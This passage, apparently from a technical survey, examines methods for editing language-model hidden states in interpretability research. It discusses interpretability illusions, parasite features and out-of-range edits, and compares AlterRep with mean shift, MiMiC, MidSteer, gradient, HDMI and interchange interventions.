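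In the feed-forward network, one direction had a large effect even though replacing all the internal numbers slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, although that part had no effect by itself. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the network's weights with random ones. For the direction in the hidden state, removing the disconnected part made little difference.

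### Are these effects illusions?

Makelov and colleagues call the feed-forward result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, responded to this label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such effects as facts about the geometry of hidden states. A direction that carries information will often have a disconnected part, because the inputs can vary in ways that the next component ignores.

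To show that the test can reject a genuine direction, they apply it to the third number in the tiny network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). The swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8 when it uses only the connected part, so 80% of the effect disappears.

This counterexample works only because the connected part has a length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues scale it to length 1, and the swap then gives 5, the full effect. Scaling makes the supposed illusion smaller here, not larger as Wu and colleagues state. However, the scaled test also wrongly passes the misleading direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The output depends on a single direction, (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of any direction lies along it. The network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

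Wu and colleagues also object that flipping about 4% of the answers is too weak an effect to count as a finding. They warn that a percentage of lost preference can exaggerate an effect. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model has lost about half its preference but gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a task, so a component is important if editing it removes half the preference, even if few answers flip.

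Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that has no influence. The two groups do agree about the hidden state. When Wu et al. repeated the search, a direction in the hidden state flipped about 70% of the answers, compared with 4% for one in the feed-forward network.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to hidden states by training edits that make the verb's number depend on the subject's gender, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". English has no such rule, so a competent model should not have learned one.

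The trick requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that controls the output. Suppose that a hidden state's first coordinate is −5 for "man" and 5 for "woman", and that its second is negative before a singular verb and positive before a plural one. Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−5, −1) and (5, −1). If an edit replaces the component of "man" along (0.71, 0.71) with that of "woman", the state moves by (5, 5) to (0, 4), and the verb becomes plural. The state moves this far because the two words differ in gender, but part of the movement is along the coordinate that controls the verb. That coordinate can be active in ordinary sentences, unlike the second number in the tiny network.

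Sutter and colleagues prove that such an edit exists whenever the inputs form two clearly separated groups along one direction, another direction controls the output, and the inputs meet a few conditions on their spread. The edit in the main theorem measures the difference between two states along one direction and moves the state along another. A second theorem, with stricter conditions, covers edits that use the same direction for both steps.

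In practice, both kinds of edit could make gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The table shows the factor by which the best edit multiplied the odds of the assigned form, calculated from the reported results.

| Model | Same direction for measuring and moving | More flexible linear edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8 | 17 |

For comparison, the flexible edit shifted the odds by a factor of about 74 for genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b. The spurious effects are smaller but would still look convincing to a researcher who believed the rule existed.

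A second example shows how this could mislead someone with a plausible hypothesis. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens, and a language model might do the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, a flexible edit at layer 20 could replace the carry information from "27 and 64" with that from "18 and 11", which has no carry, and so change the answer from 91 to 81. The same editing method could also use the carry to shift the answer by any number from 1 to 9 with at least 96.6% accuracy, even though no sensible way of adding would use a carry to add 7.

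Removing the two dimensions behind the edit lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The subspace may therefore contribute slightly to addition, but the model's accuracy hardly depends on it. However, other components may compensate for the loss.

### What carries over to AlterRep

None of these studies tested AlterRep, which has one important protection against misleading combinations. Distributed alignment search looks for directions that change the output, so it will tend to find a misleading combination if one exists. AlterRep gets its directions from INLP, which looks only for those that predict a label. Each INLP probe's weight vector is a sum of multiples of training states, so it must be zero in any direction where every training state is zero. In the tiny network, all hidden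 states are multiples of (1, 0, 1), so a probe's weight vector would be too, and AlterRep would leave the second number at zero.

The protection is weaker for a direction that is only nearly inactive. Suppose the class averages are (1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01), and the coordinates vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The best probe weights each coordinate by the difference between the averages divided by the variance, which gives 2 / 1 = 2 for the first and 0.02 / 0.01 = 2 for the second. AlterRep with α = 1 would move (1, 0.01) to (−0.01, −1), which puts the second coordinate about ten standard deviations from either class average. An SVM's penalty on large weights makes this less likely, because such a small coordinate needs a large weight to affect the score.

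AlterRep always measures and moves along the same directions, so the main theorem in *Parasite Features* does not apply to it. The theorem for edits with a single direction is more relevant. Its conditions are strict because swapping components cannot enlarge the difference between two states, which AlterRep can do through α. A swap between states at 2 and −2 moves each by 4, while AlterRep with α = 4 moves each by 10. A direction that mixes two unrelated properties would therefore mislead AlterRep at least as easily as it would mislead a swap. This does not show that INLP finds such directions, and Sutter and colleagues only speculate that probes might find them by coincidence. The correlated variation and correlated labels in the earlier examples are more specific reasons to expect it.

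AlterRep has the advantage of editing the hidden state. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it, so no information can bypass the edit at that position. Makelov and colleagues also compared their hidden-state direction with the direction to which the three attention heads were most sensitive. The cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. A researcher could similarly compare INLP's directions with the gradient of the verb preference, but this would identify a direction that controls the verb without establishing what that direction means in ordinary sentences.

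*Parasite Features* suggests a stronger control than random subspaces. A researcher could train INLP on the subject's gender, apply AlterRep with the usual settings, and measure the change in verb number. Unlike random directions, the gender directions would capture real differences between sentences. If this edit also changed the verb's number, a similar effect from editing number or clause boundaries would be much weaker evidence that those properties caused the change.

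### Edited states outside the normal range

Even a direction the model uses can give misleading results if the edit goes too far. In the covariance example, AlterRep with α = 4 moved the average plural state to 5.6 standard deviations from the singular average. Only about one singular state in five million would be that far away.

Suppose a later neuron becomes active when the second coordinate exceeds the first by more than 4. The average difference is 1 for singular states and −1 for plural ones, with a standard deviation of 0.63 in both classes, so the neuron is almost never active in ordinary sentences. After the edit with α = 4, the difference is 4.49 and the neuron becomes active. If it makes singular verbs more likely, the edit will seem to work through subject number when it actually works through this neuron. With α = 1, the difference is 1.2 and the neuron stays inactive.

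Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) discuss such cases in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, the paper distinguishes harmless divergence, where the unusual part of a state has no effect on later computation, from pernicious divergence, where it activates something that is normally inactive. An unusual state therefore discredits an experiment only if the unusual part causes the effect.

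Checking whether the edited state is within the normal range can reveal side effects of too strong an edit, but not those of an edit in the wrong direction, so it is not enough to validate an edit. In the covariance example with α = 1, the edited state was 1.0 standard deviation from the singular average, well within the normal range, even though the edit had changed the nearby noun. A parasite feature can also lead to a state that the model often produces, but for other sentences.

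For AlterRep, the simplest check is to compare each edited state's distance from the target class with the distances of real states from that class. The standard deviation along each INLP direction is a useful first measure, but correlations also matter. In the example, the edited state's two coordinates are 1.0 and 2.4 standard deviations from the singular averages, which seems much less extreme than 5.6. Lowering α until the edited states fall within the range of real ones, and checking whether the effect survives, would be more informative than showing similar trends at several large values of α.

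### Turning edited states back into text

Most checks look for side effects that the researcher thought of in advance. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, turn edited vectors back into text instead, so that unexpected changes become visible. The method has three steps:

1. A language model converts a short biography into a single vector, the average of its last-layer hidden states.
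2. A linear edit changes the vector's gender.
3. A second model generates a text to match the edited vector. It drafts a text, compares the draft's vector with the target, and revises the draft repeatedly.

The researchers also reconstructed each biography from its unedited vector, which separates the effects of the edit from errors in the reconstruction.

One unedited reconstruction describes a Dr. Ahn who is certified by the American Board of Pediatrics. An edit from male to female changes the pronoun, but it also changes the certifying body to the "American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics". In another biography, the edit changes the lawyer Barry Wax to "Ms. Wax" and adds family law to the practice areas. A stronger edit produces a "Ms. Barry" who practices family law, including child custody.

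These edits used the method of Singh and colleagues, which matches the average and covariance of the hidden states to those of the other class. Avitan and colleagues asked people to judge the gender of the person in each text. The edits raised the share judged male from 3% to 82% in biographies of women, and the share judged female from 10% to 86% in biographies of men. They also changed more than gender. Words such as "developer" and "managers" became more common after edits from female to male, while "classrooms" and "caring" became less common. Edits from male to female often replaced "Dr." with "Ms."

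Whether these are side effects depends on what "gender" means in the experiment. The biographies reflect real differences in men's and women's professions, so an edit that moves the average female vector to the average male one will also change information about profession. That may be acceptable in a study of how a model associates gender with work, but it would be a serious problem in a study of whether gender alone affects a prediction, because the model might be responding to a change from nurse to doctor.

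Erasing gender with LEACE gave less expected results. People judged 66% of the biographies of women to be about men, up from 11% before the erasure, and found the gender unclear in only 8%. The model that writes the text learned from biographies that nearly always reveal gender, so it may choose one even when the vector contains no information about it. The results therefore need not mean that the vectors encoded the opposite gender.

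The reconstructions also sometimes change numbers and places even when no edit is made. A classifier trained on unedited reconstructions identified professions with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the original biographies. A single example like Dr. Ahn's is therefore weak evidence. Changes in word frequency over thousands of biographies are stronger evidence, because Avitan and colleagues measured them against the unedited reconstructions.

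The method would need some changes to work with AlterRep, which edits the hidden state of one masked word. That state may not contain enough information to reconstruct the sentence. A text generator would also tend to produce a normal sentence even from a very abnormal state, which would hide that α was too large. This problem would show up as a much larger distance between the edited state and the state of the reconstructed sentence than is found for unedited states. Such a gap would mean that the generator could not find an ordinary sentence that matches the edit.

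## How do other edits compare with reflection across the boundary?

AlterRep computes the new value of a property by changing the sign of the old one, so it assumes, for example, that singular is the mirror image of plural. Other edits take the new value from the average state of the target class, the rest of the hidden state, a nonlinear probe, the model's output words or a real sentence. The source of the new value determines how much of the property an edit can change and how much a researcher can learn from a change in the output.

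### Adding the difference between averages

The simplest alternative is the mean shift. If μₛ is the average state of the source class (plural subjects, for example) and μₜ is the average of the target class, the edit is

h′ = h + μₜ − μₛ.

Another edit shifts every hidden state of the source class by the difference between the target and source class averages. It requires labelled hidden states but no probe. Singh and colleagues proved that, among affine edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) that change only source-class states, this shift makes the two averages equal while moving the states the least, measured by average squared distance.

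Any edit that makes the averages equal must move the source states by μₜ − μₛ on average. The average squared distance they move is the squared length of this average move plus the variance of the individual moves around it. Moving every state by the same vector makes the variance zero, so it minimizes the average squared distance. This minimum doesn't guarantee that every state crosses a probe's boundary or that the model's verb changes.

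In the earlier covariance example, the class averages were (1, 0) for plural and (−1, 0) for singular, and the best probe pointed along (1, −0.8). The mean shift adds (−2, 0) to every plural state. The table compares this shift with AlterRep's reflection for one probe at α = 1, using the Mahalanobis distance from the singular average.

| Plural state | After mean shift | Distance | After reflection | Distance |
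|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−0.22, 0.98) | 1.0 |
| (1.8, 1) | (−0.2, 1) | 1.0 | (0.58, 1.98) | 2.0 |

The mean shift moves the average plural state exactly to the average singular state and leaves the second coordinate, which stands for the nearby noun, unchanged. Both classes have the same covariance here, so a state typical of plurals becomes equally typical of singulars.

Reflection is better than the shift at moving individual states across the boundary, because it moves every state that scores as plural. In this example, the shift leaves about 5% of plural states on the plural side because their probe scores are so high. The same share of real singular states lies on that side, so the shift reproduces the overlap between the classes.

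The mean shift also requires knowing the class of each state before editing it. It would move an average singular state from (−1, 0) to (−3, 0), but AlterRep with α = 1 would leave alone any state that its probes already classify as singular. In agreement experiments, the researcher knows whether the subject is singular or plural. When Singh and colleagues edited the gender of biographies, they chose which states to change using a small neural network that was right 96.8% of the time.

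### Matching the covariance

The mean shift leaves each class's covariance as it was. Singh and colleagues therefore derive a second edit, MiMiC (Minimally Modified Counterfactuals), which matches both the averages and the covariances. Let S be the covariance matrix of the source class and T that of the target class. The edit has the form

h′ = μₜ + W(h − μₛ).

The edited states have covariance WSWᵀ, so W must satisfy WSWᵀ = T. Many matrices do, and the derivation picks the one that moves the states least:

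1. Expand the average squared distance, writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It equals |μₜ − μₛ|² + tr(S) + tr(T) − 2 tr(WS). Only the last term depends on W, so tr(WS) should be as large as possible.
2. Write every solution as W = T^½ Q S^−½, where Q is a rotation or reflection. Then tr(WS) = tr(Q S^½ T^½).
3. Choose Q to make Q S^½ T^½ symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, which gives the largest possible trace.

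Substituting this Q gives

W = S^−½ (S^½ T S^½)^½ S^−½.

Knott and Smith showed in 1984 that the same formula transforms one normal distribution into another with the smallest average squared distance between each point's old and new positions. One line of the proof by Singh and colleagues swaps the two covariance matrices, but their final formula is correct.

In one dimension, W is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. This scaling helps in the earlier example, where plural states had a second coordinate near 0 and singular ones had 3 or −3. If the plural states' standard deviation in that coordinate is 0.1, MiMiC multiplies the coordinate by 30 and moves (2, 0.1) to (−2, 3), where singular states lie. But it moves (2, 0.02) to (−2, 0.6), where there are none, because covariance does not capture that the singular states form two clusters.

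In the profession experiments described earlier, matching the covariance lowered the accuracy of BERT's classifier by only 1.4 percentage points. After MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, the share expected by chance.

Singh and colleagues also used both edits to make GPT-2 Large produce less toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 25% to 16% with the mean shift and to 9% with MiMiC. Perplexity, measured by a larger model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the mean shift and to 30.7 with MiMiC, so the stronger edit produced less natural text. DExperts, which steers generation with additional trained models, reduced the toxic share to 2% with a perplexity of 27.2.

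MiMiC needs far more data than the mean shift because it must estimate a covariance matrix for each class, and each matrix has 295,296 distinct entries for BERT-base.

### Predicting the new value from the rest of the state

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, keep the part of the state that is uncorrelated with the property and replace the rest with a prediction. For each value z of the property, they take the texts with that value and fit a linear regression that predicts the replaced part from the kept part, h_K:

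h′ = h_K + W_z h_K + b_z.

This works for any number of values. In the covariance example, the kept part is the second coordinate, and the regression for singular states predicts a first coordinate of −1 + 0.8 × the second. The regression moves (1.8, 1) to (−0.2, 1), as the mean shift does. It also moves (2.5, 1) to (−0.2, 1), because it discards how strongly plural the original state was. The mean shift moves (2.5, 1) to (0.5, 1).

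Lemberger and Saillenfest justify this with Pearl's theory. They treat the replaced part as a prediction plus random noise, with separate noise for each value of the property. A plural text's deviation from its prediction then gives no information about its singular counterpart, and the edited state is the average over the possible counterparts. If the noise were the same for both values, the deviation would carry over, and with equal covariances the result would be the mean shift. They reject shared noise because nothing about how people produce texts implies such a fixed relation between the two versions. Their assumption of complete independence is also hard to justify, since singular and plural versions of the same sentence would share almost everything except number.

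They tested the edit against rewritten texts. In synthetic sentences, a mood classifier made the same prediction from the edited state as from a sentence rewritten to change gender or race about 83% of the time. When the classifier's training data linked mood to the edited property, agreement fell to 72% for gender and 74% for race. In restaurant reviews that people had rewritten, changing the food from bad to good raised a classifier's predicted rating by 1.83 stars, and the edit raised it by 2.15. For service, the rewriting raised the rating by 1.36 stars and the edit raised it by 2.02, almost 50% more.

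These classifiers work directly on BERT's final states, so the test does not show whether later layers would respond to an edited state as they do to a rewritten sentence.

### Switching one concept for another

Reflection turns each of two values into the other. This is harmless when a researcher edits only plural subjects, but it is a problem when a permanent change to a model should turn horses into motorcycles and leave motorcycles alone. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) treats the two cases separately.

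For the two-way swap, they look for the affine edit that moves states least while reversing the sign of the covariance between the state and the label. With δ for the difference between the class averages, μ for the overall average and Σ for the covariance of all states, their solution for a two-valued property can be written as

h′ = h − 2 [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

Gaintseva and colleagues call this edit LEACE-Switch. It measures a state along the direction that best separates the classes but moves it along the difference between the class averages. This is the same correction as the Σ-based reflection described earlier, and it takes (1.8, 1) to (−0.2, 1). If the states have equal variance in all directions, it becomes an ordinary reflection. Their result therefore shows that reflection is optimal in one sense under this condition, which hidden states rarely meet without preprocessing.

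MidSteer is the one-way version. Let a be the covariance between the hidden state and a label for the source concept, and c the same for the target concept. The edit must give the source label the covariance that the target label had before, again with the least movement:

h′ = h + [aᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / aᵀΣ⁻¹a] (c − a).

The fraction measures how much of the source concept a state contains, and the edit converts that amount into the target concept. Suppose Σ is the identity matrix, the overall average is zero, a = (1, 0) for horses and c = (0, 1) for motorcycles. MidSteer moves (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. A reflection that swaps the two would also move (0, 1) to (1, 0).

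Gaintseva and colleagues tested this in SDXL, an image generator. In the table, the motorcycle score measures how well images match the word "motorcycle", and a lower FID means the edit changed the images less.

| Edit | Motorcycle score, horse prompts | Motorcycle score, motorcycle prompts | FID, motorcycle prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 | – |
| Ordinary reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 |
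| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 |

All three edits turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer preserved the motorcycles.

The results for abstract concepts are less clear. When the researchers tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer at its highest strength lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while ordinary reflection at the same strength left it at 0.380. MidSteer also kept the score for unrelated concepts at its original level, whereas reflection reduced it from 8.46 to 3.11. But the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, so the edit reduced toxicity without visibly increasing helpfulness.

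When violence was switched to peace in SDXL, full-strength MidSteer reduced the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, while reflection reduced it to 20.8. The MidSteer paper reports a higher peace score for reflection (96.5) than for MidSteer (94.0), although it describes MidSteer's as the strongest. MidSteer also changed the images more. A weaker MidSteer edit was a better compromise. It reduced violence more and changed the images less than full-strength reflection, but its peace score was only 90.5.

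Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the covariances from about 1,000 examples of each concept and 50,000 general examples. For grammatical number, MidSteer has no advantage over LEACE-Switch. If every subject is either singular or plural, the two labels have opposite covariances, so c = −a and MidSteer reduces to LEACE-Switch.

### Following a nonlinear probe

A gradient edit uses a probe trained to predict the property. It keeps the probe fixed and changes the hidden state to reduce a loss L, which measures how far the probe's prediction is from the desired value. The gradient of L with respect to the state is the direction in which a small change increases L fastest, so the edit moves the state in the opposite direction.

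Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, repeat this in very small steps until the loss has failed to improve for 5,000 steps in a row. They set no limit on how far the state can move. FGSM, a method that other researchers developed to fool image classifiers, takes one large step with a fixed limit:

h′ = h − ε × sign(gradient of L).

PGD takes several smaller steps and, after each one, brings any number that has changed by more than ε back within the limit.

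With a linear classifier, the gradient always lies along w, so following it without FGSM's sign function moves the state along the same line as a reflection. A nonlinear probe's gradient can point in a different direction for each state. In the example with singular states at 3 and −3 on the second coordinate, it can push a plural state at 0.1 upward and one at −0.1 downward, which no reflection could do.

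Tucker and colleagues found that this extra reach mattered in a large version of BERT. They edited the hidden states of ambiguous sentences towards one of two parses, as in the later experiments with dropout probes. When they used a three-layer probe that predicted distances between words in the parse tree, edits in layers including 6 to 14 made plural verbs more likely where the parse required them. A linear distance probe had a weaker effect, and a probe for word depth had no consistent effect. In the question-answering version of BERT, these edits changed the parse that the probe predicted but hardly affected the answers, although dropout probes later had an effect there.

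This flexibility makes the edit harder to control. The probe is reliable only near the states it was trained on, and the edit makes whatever change will alter the probe's prediction, which may exploit a quirk of the probe unrelated to the property. The sign function in FGSM makes this worse because it moves every number in the state by ε, whether the gradient for that number is 10 or 0.001. With ε = 0.112, the best value for BERT in the benchmark by Canby and colleagues, a state of 768 numbers moves a total distance of 3.1, mostly spread over numbers that barely affect the probe. This may be one reason gradient edits disturbed the bystander noun so much in BERT's last layer, although they were more reliable than AlterRep in most of the other models.

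### Following the output words

Khorasani and colleagues drop the probe altogether. Their method, HDMI (Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention), uses the gradient of the difference between two word scores:

h ← h + α × gradient of (logit of "are" − logit of "is").

The edit repeats the step 30 times with α = 1. At the last layer, each word's logit is the dot product of the state and a fixed vector for that word, plus a constant, so the gradient is always d = u_are − u_is.

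Suppose the vector for "are" is (2, 1) and that for "is" is (0, 1). At h = (−1, 3), the logits are 1 and 3, so the model prefers "is". One step adds d = (2, 0), which gives (1, 3) and logits of 5 and 3. Khorasani and colleagues prove that no other move of the same length can change the difference between the logits by more. A move chosen only to raise the target word's logit is less efficient because it may raise the other logit too. It can even make the model favor the other word more strongly. If the vector for "is" were twice the vector for "are", every step that raised the logit of "are" would raise that of "is" by double the amount.

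HDMI's efficiency makes it poor evidence about how a model chooses a verb. At the last layer, adding d must raise "are" relative to "is", even in a network with random weights. The same method would work just as well for unrelated words such as "banana" and "Tuesday", so its success doesn't show that the model uses a property that distinguishes the two words. At earlier layers, success shows only that some change to the state can influence the two words, which is true of almost any layer that feeds into the output.

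HDMI also cannot separate two properties that predict the same change in the output. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", a switch from "is" to "are" could come from changing the subject's number or from placing the blank inside the relative clause. HDMI produces the same edit in both cases because its objective contains only the two words. AlterRep uses labels for each property, so it learns a different direction for each.

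Khorasani and colleagues evaluate HDMI with validation probes rather than by its effect on the output. For Llama on the Wikipedia sentences, HDMI's reliability was 0.87, higher than AlterRep's. But they edited the last layer, where changing the verb scores alone could change what a probe for grammatical number predicts.

A better test would check for effects that the objective does not include. For example, if the edit makes the subject plural, the model should later prefer "themselves" to "itself". The paper gives such an example, using a version of HDMI that adjusts earlier words to suit a later edit. After the researchers changed "took his own bag" to "took her own bag", the model began its next sentence with "She". They conclude that the hidden state now encodes female gender, but "her" was by then part of the text the model was continuing, so the word itself could explain the "She".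 The subject was still "the boy", which suggests that the change did not reach the earlier part of the sentence.

HDMI is therefore more useful for controlling an output than for explaining it. It can also serve as a baseline, because it gives the shortest last-layer edit that would switch the model's prediction from one verb form to the other. If AlterRep has to move a state much further to make the same change, most of that movement must be in directions that don't separate the two forms.

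### Copying the value from a real sentence

An interchange edit runs the model on two sentences and copies part of one hidden state into the other. If P projects onto the subspace of interest, the edited state is

h′ = (h − Ph) + Ph_other.

To change "the boy with the keys" to plural, a researcher would copy Ph_other from "the boys with the keys". The copied value comes from a real plural, so the researcher doesn't have to choose an edit strength, and singular and plural don't have to be opposites. In the earlier example, plural states were at 10 and singular ones at 6. Copying moves a plural state to 6, whereas AlterRep moves it to −10. Copying also works for properties with many values.

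The researcher still has to find the subspace, for example with distributed alignment search, the method that found a misleading direction in GPT-2 Small. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it to test hypotheses about the algorithm a model follows. If the hypothesis is right, copying the subspace should change the model's output in the same way that changing the matching variable changes the algorithm's output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual measure of success, interchange intervention accuracy, which equals 1 when every intervention has the same effect on the model and the algorithm. In the original search, the researcher chose the number of dimensions by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns it during training.

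Even a perfect match between a subspace and a variable can be misleading. In one experiment, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another. But the subspace consisted of parts that encoded the identities of the words, so copying it changed the relation by replacing the words.

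*RAVEL* (2024) tests whether methods can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. It compares five families of methods on Llama2-7B. The best was a version of distributed alignment search trained on several objectives at once, so that copying the subspace changes the intended attribute and preserves the rest. This training makes side effects less likely, but only for attributes that the researcher has listed.

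Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, compared copying a real value with constructing one in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They showed the model one country's flag, such as Canada's, and edited its hidden states towards a second country, such as Australia. One edit copied a subspace from a run with the second country's flag. The other erased the first country's directions and added an average direction for the second.

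Copying changed almost every answer about the country. It also changed almost every answer about the country's capital, such as "Ottawa" to "Canberra", when the subspace included five directions chosen to reconstruct the hidden state for each country. When the subspace instead included directions for about eight forms of the country's name, copying changed fewer than half of the answers about capitals. The constructed edit became less successful with more directions. It suppressed the original capital more strongly than copying did, but it also made the new capital less likely.

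The capital is a better test than the country because the edit does not target it directly. Huang and Wang also excluded words for the capitals when they chose the directions. But they copied from a run with the Australian flag that had to answer the same question about the capital, and they edited every layer. In late layers, the copied part may have contained some information about "Canberra", because the directions for related words can overlap. Copying from a run with a different question, or editing only early layers, would reduce this risk.

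Interchange edits also need suitable pairs of sentences. These are easy to find in English for grammatical number, but a sentence with a relative clause has no exact counterpart in which the main verb belongs to that clause. If the two sentences differ in anything else that the subspace encodes, the edit copies that difference too. Although both parts of the edited state come from real runs, the model may never produce them in combination.

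To edit grammatical number, a researcher could combine the two approaches by finding the rowspace with INLP and then replacing the hidden state's component in that rowspace with the one from a matching sentence. This would avoid AlterRep's mirror-image assumption without choosing directions by their effect on the output.

### Data, guarantees and weaknesses

| Edit | Data needed | Guarantee | Main weakness |
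|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Labelled states | All INLP probes predict the new value, if they are orthogonal and their boundaries pass through the origin | Assumes the two values are mirror images |
| Mean shift | Labelled states, and the class of each state to edit | Equal averages with the least movement | Leaves differences in spread |
| MiMiC | As for the mean shift, but many more states | Equal averages and covariances with the least movement among affine edits | Hard to estimate, and misses clusters |
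| Regression | Labelled states | Least-squares prediction of the replaced part | Discards the strength of the original value |
| MidSteer | Examples of both concepts and a large general sample | One-way switch of covariance with the least movement among affine edits | Same as a two-way swap if the concepts cover all cases |
| Gradient edits | Labelled states for a nonlinear probe | FGSM and PGD limit the change to each number | Can exploit quirks of the probe |
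| HDMI | A source word and a target word | Largest change in the score difference for its length, at the last layer | Changes the words whether or not the model uses the property |
| Interchange edits | Matched inputs, plus expected outputs for a trained subspace | The copied part comes from a real run | Good pairs may not exist, and a trained subspace can mislead |
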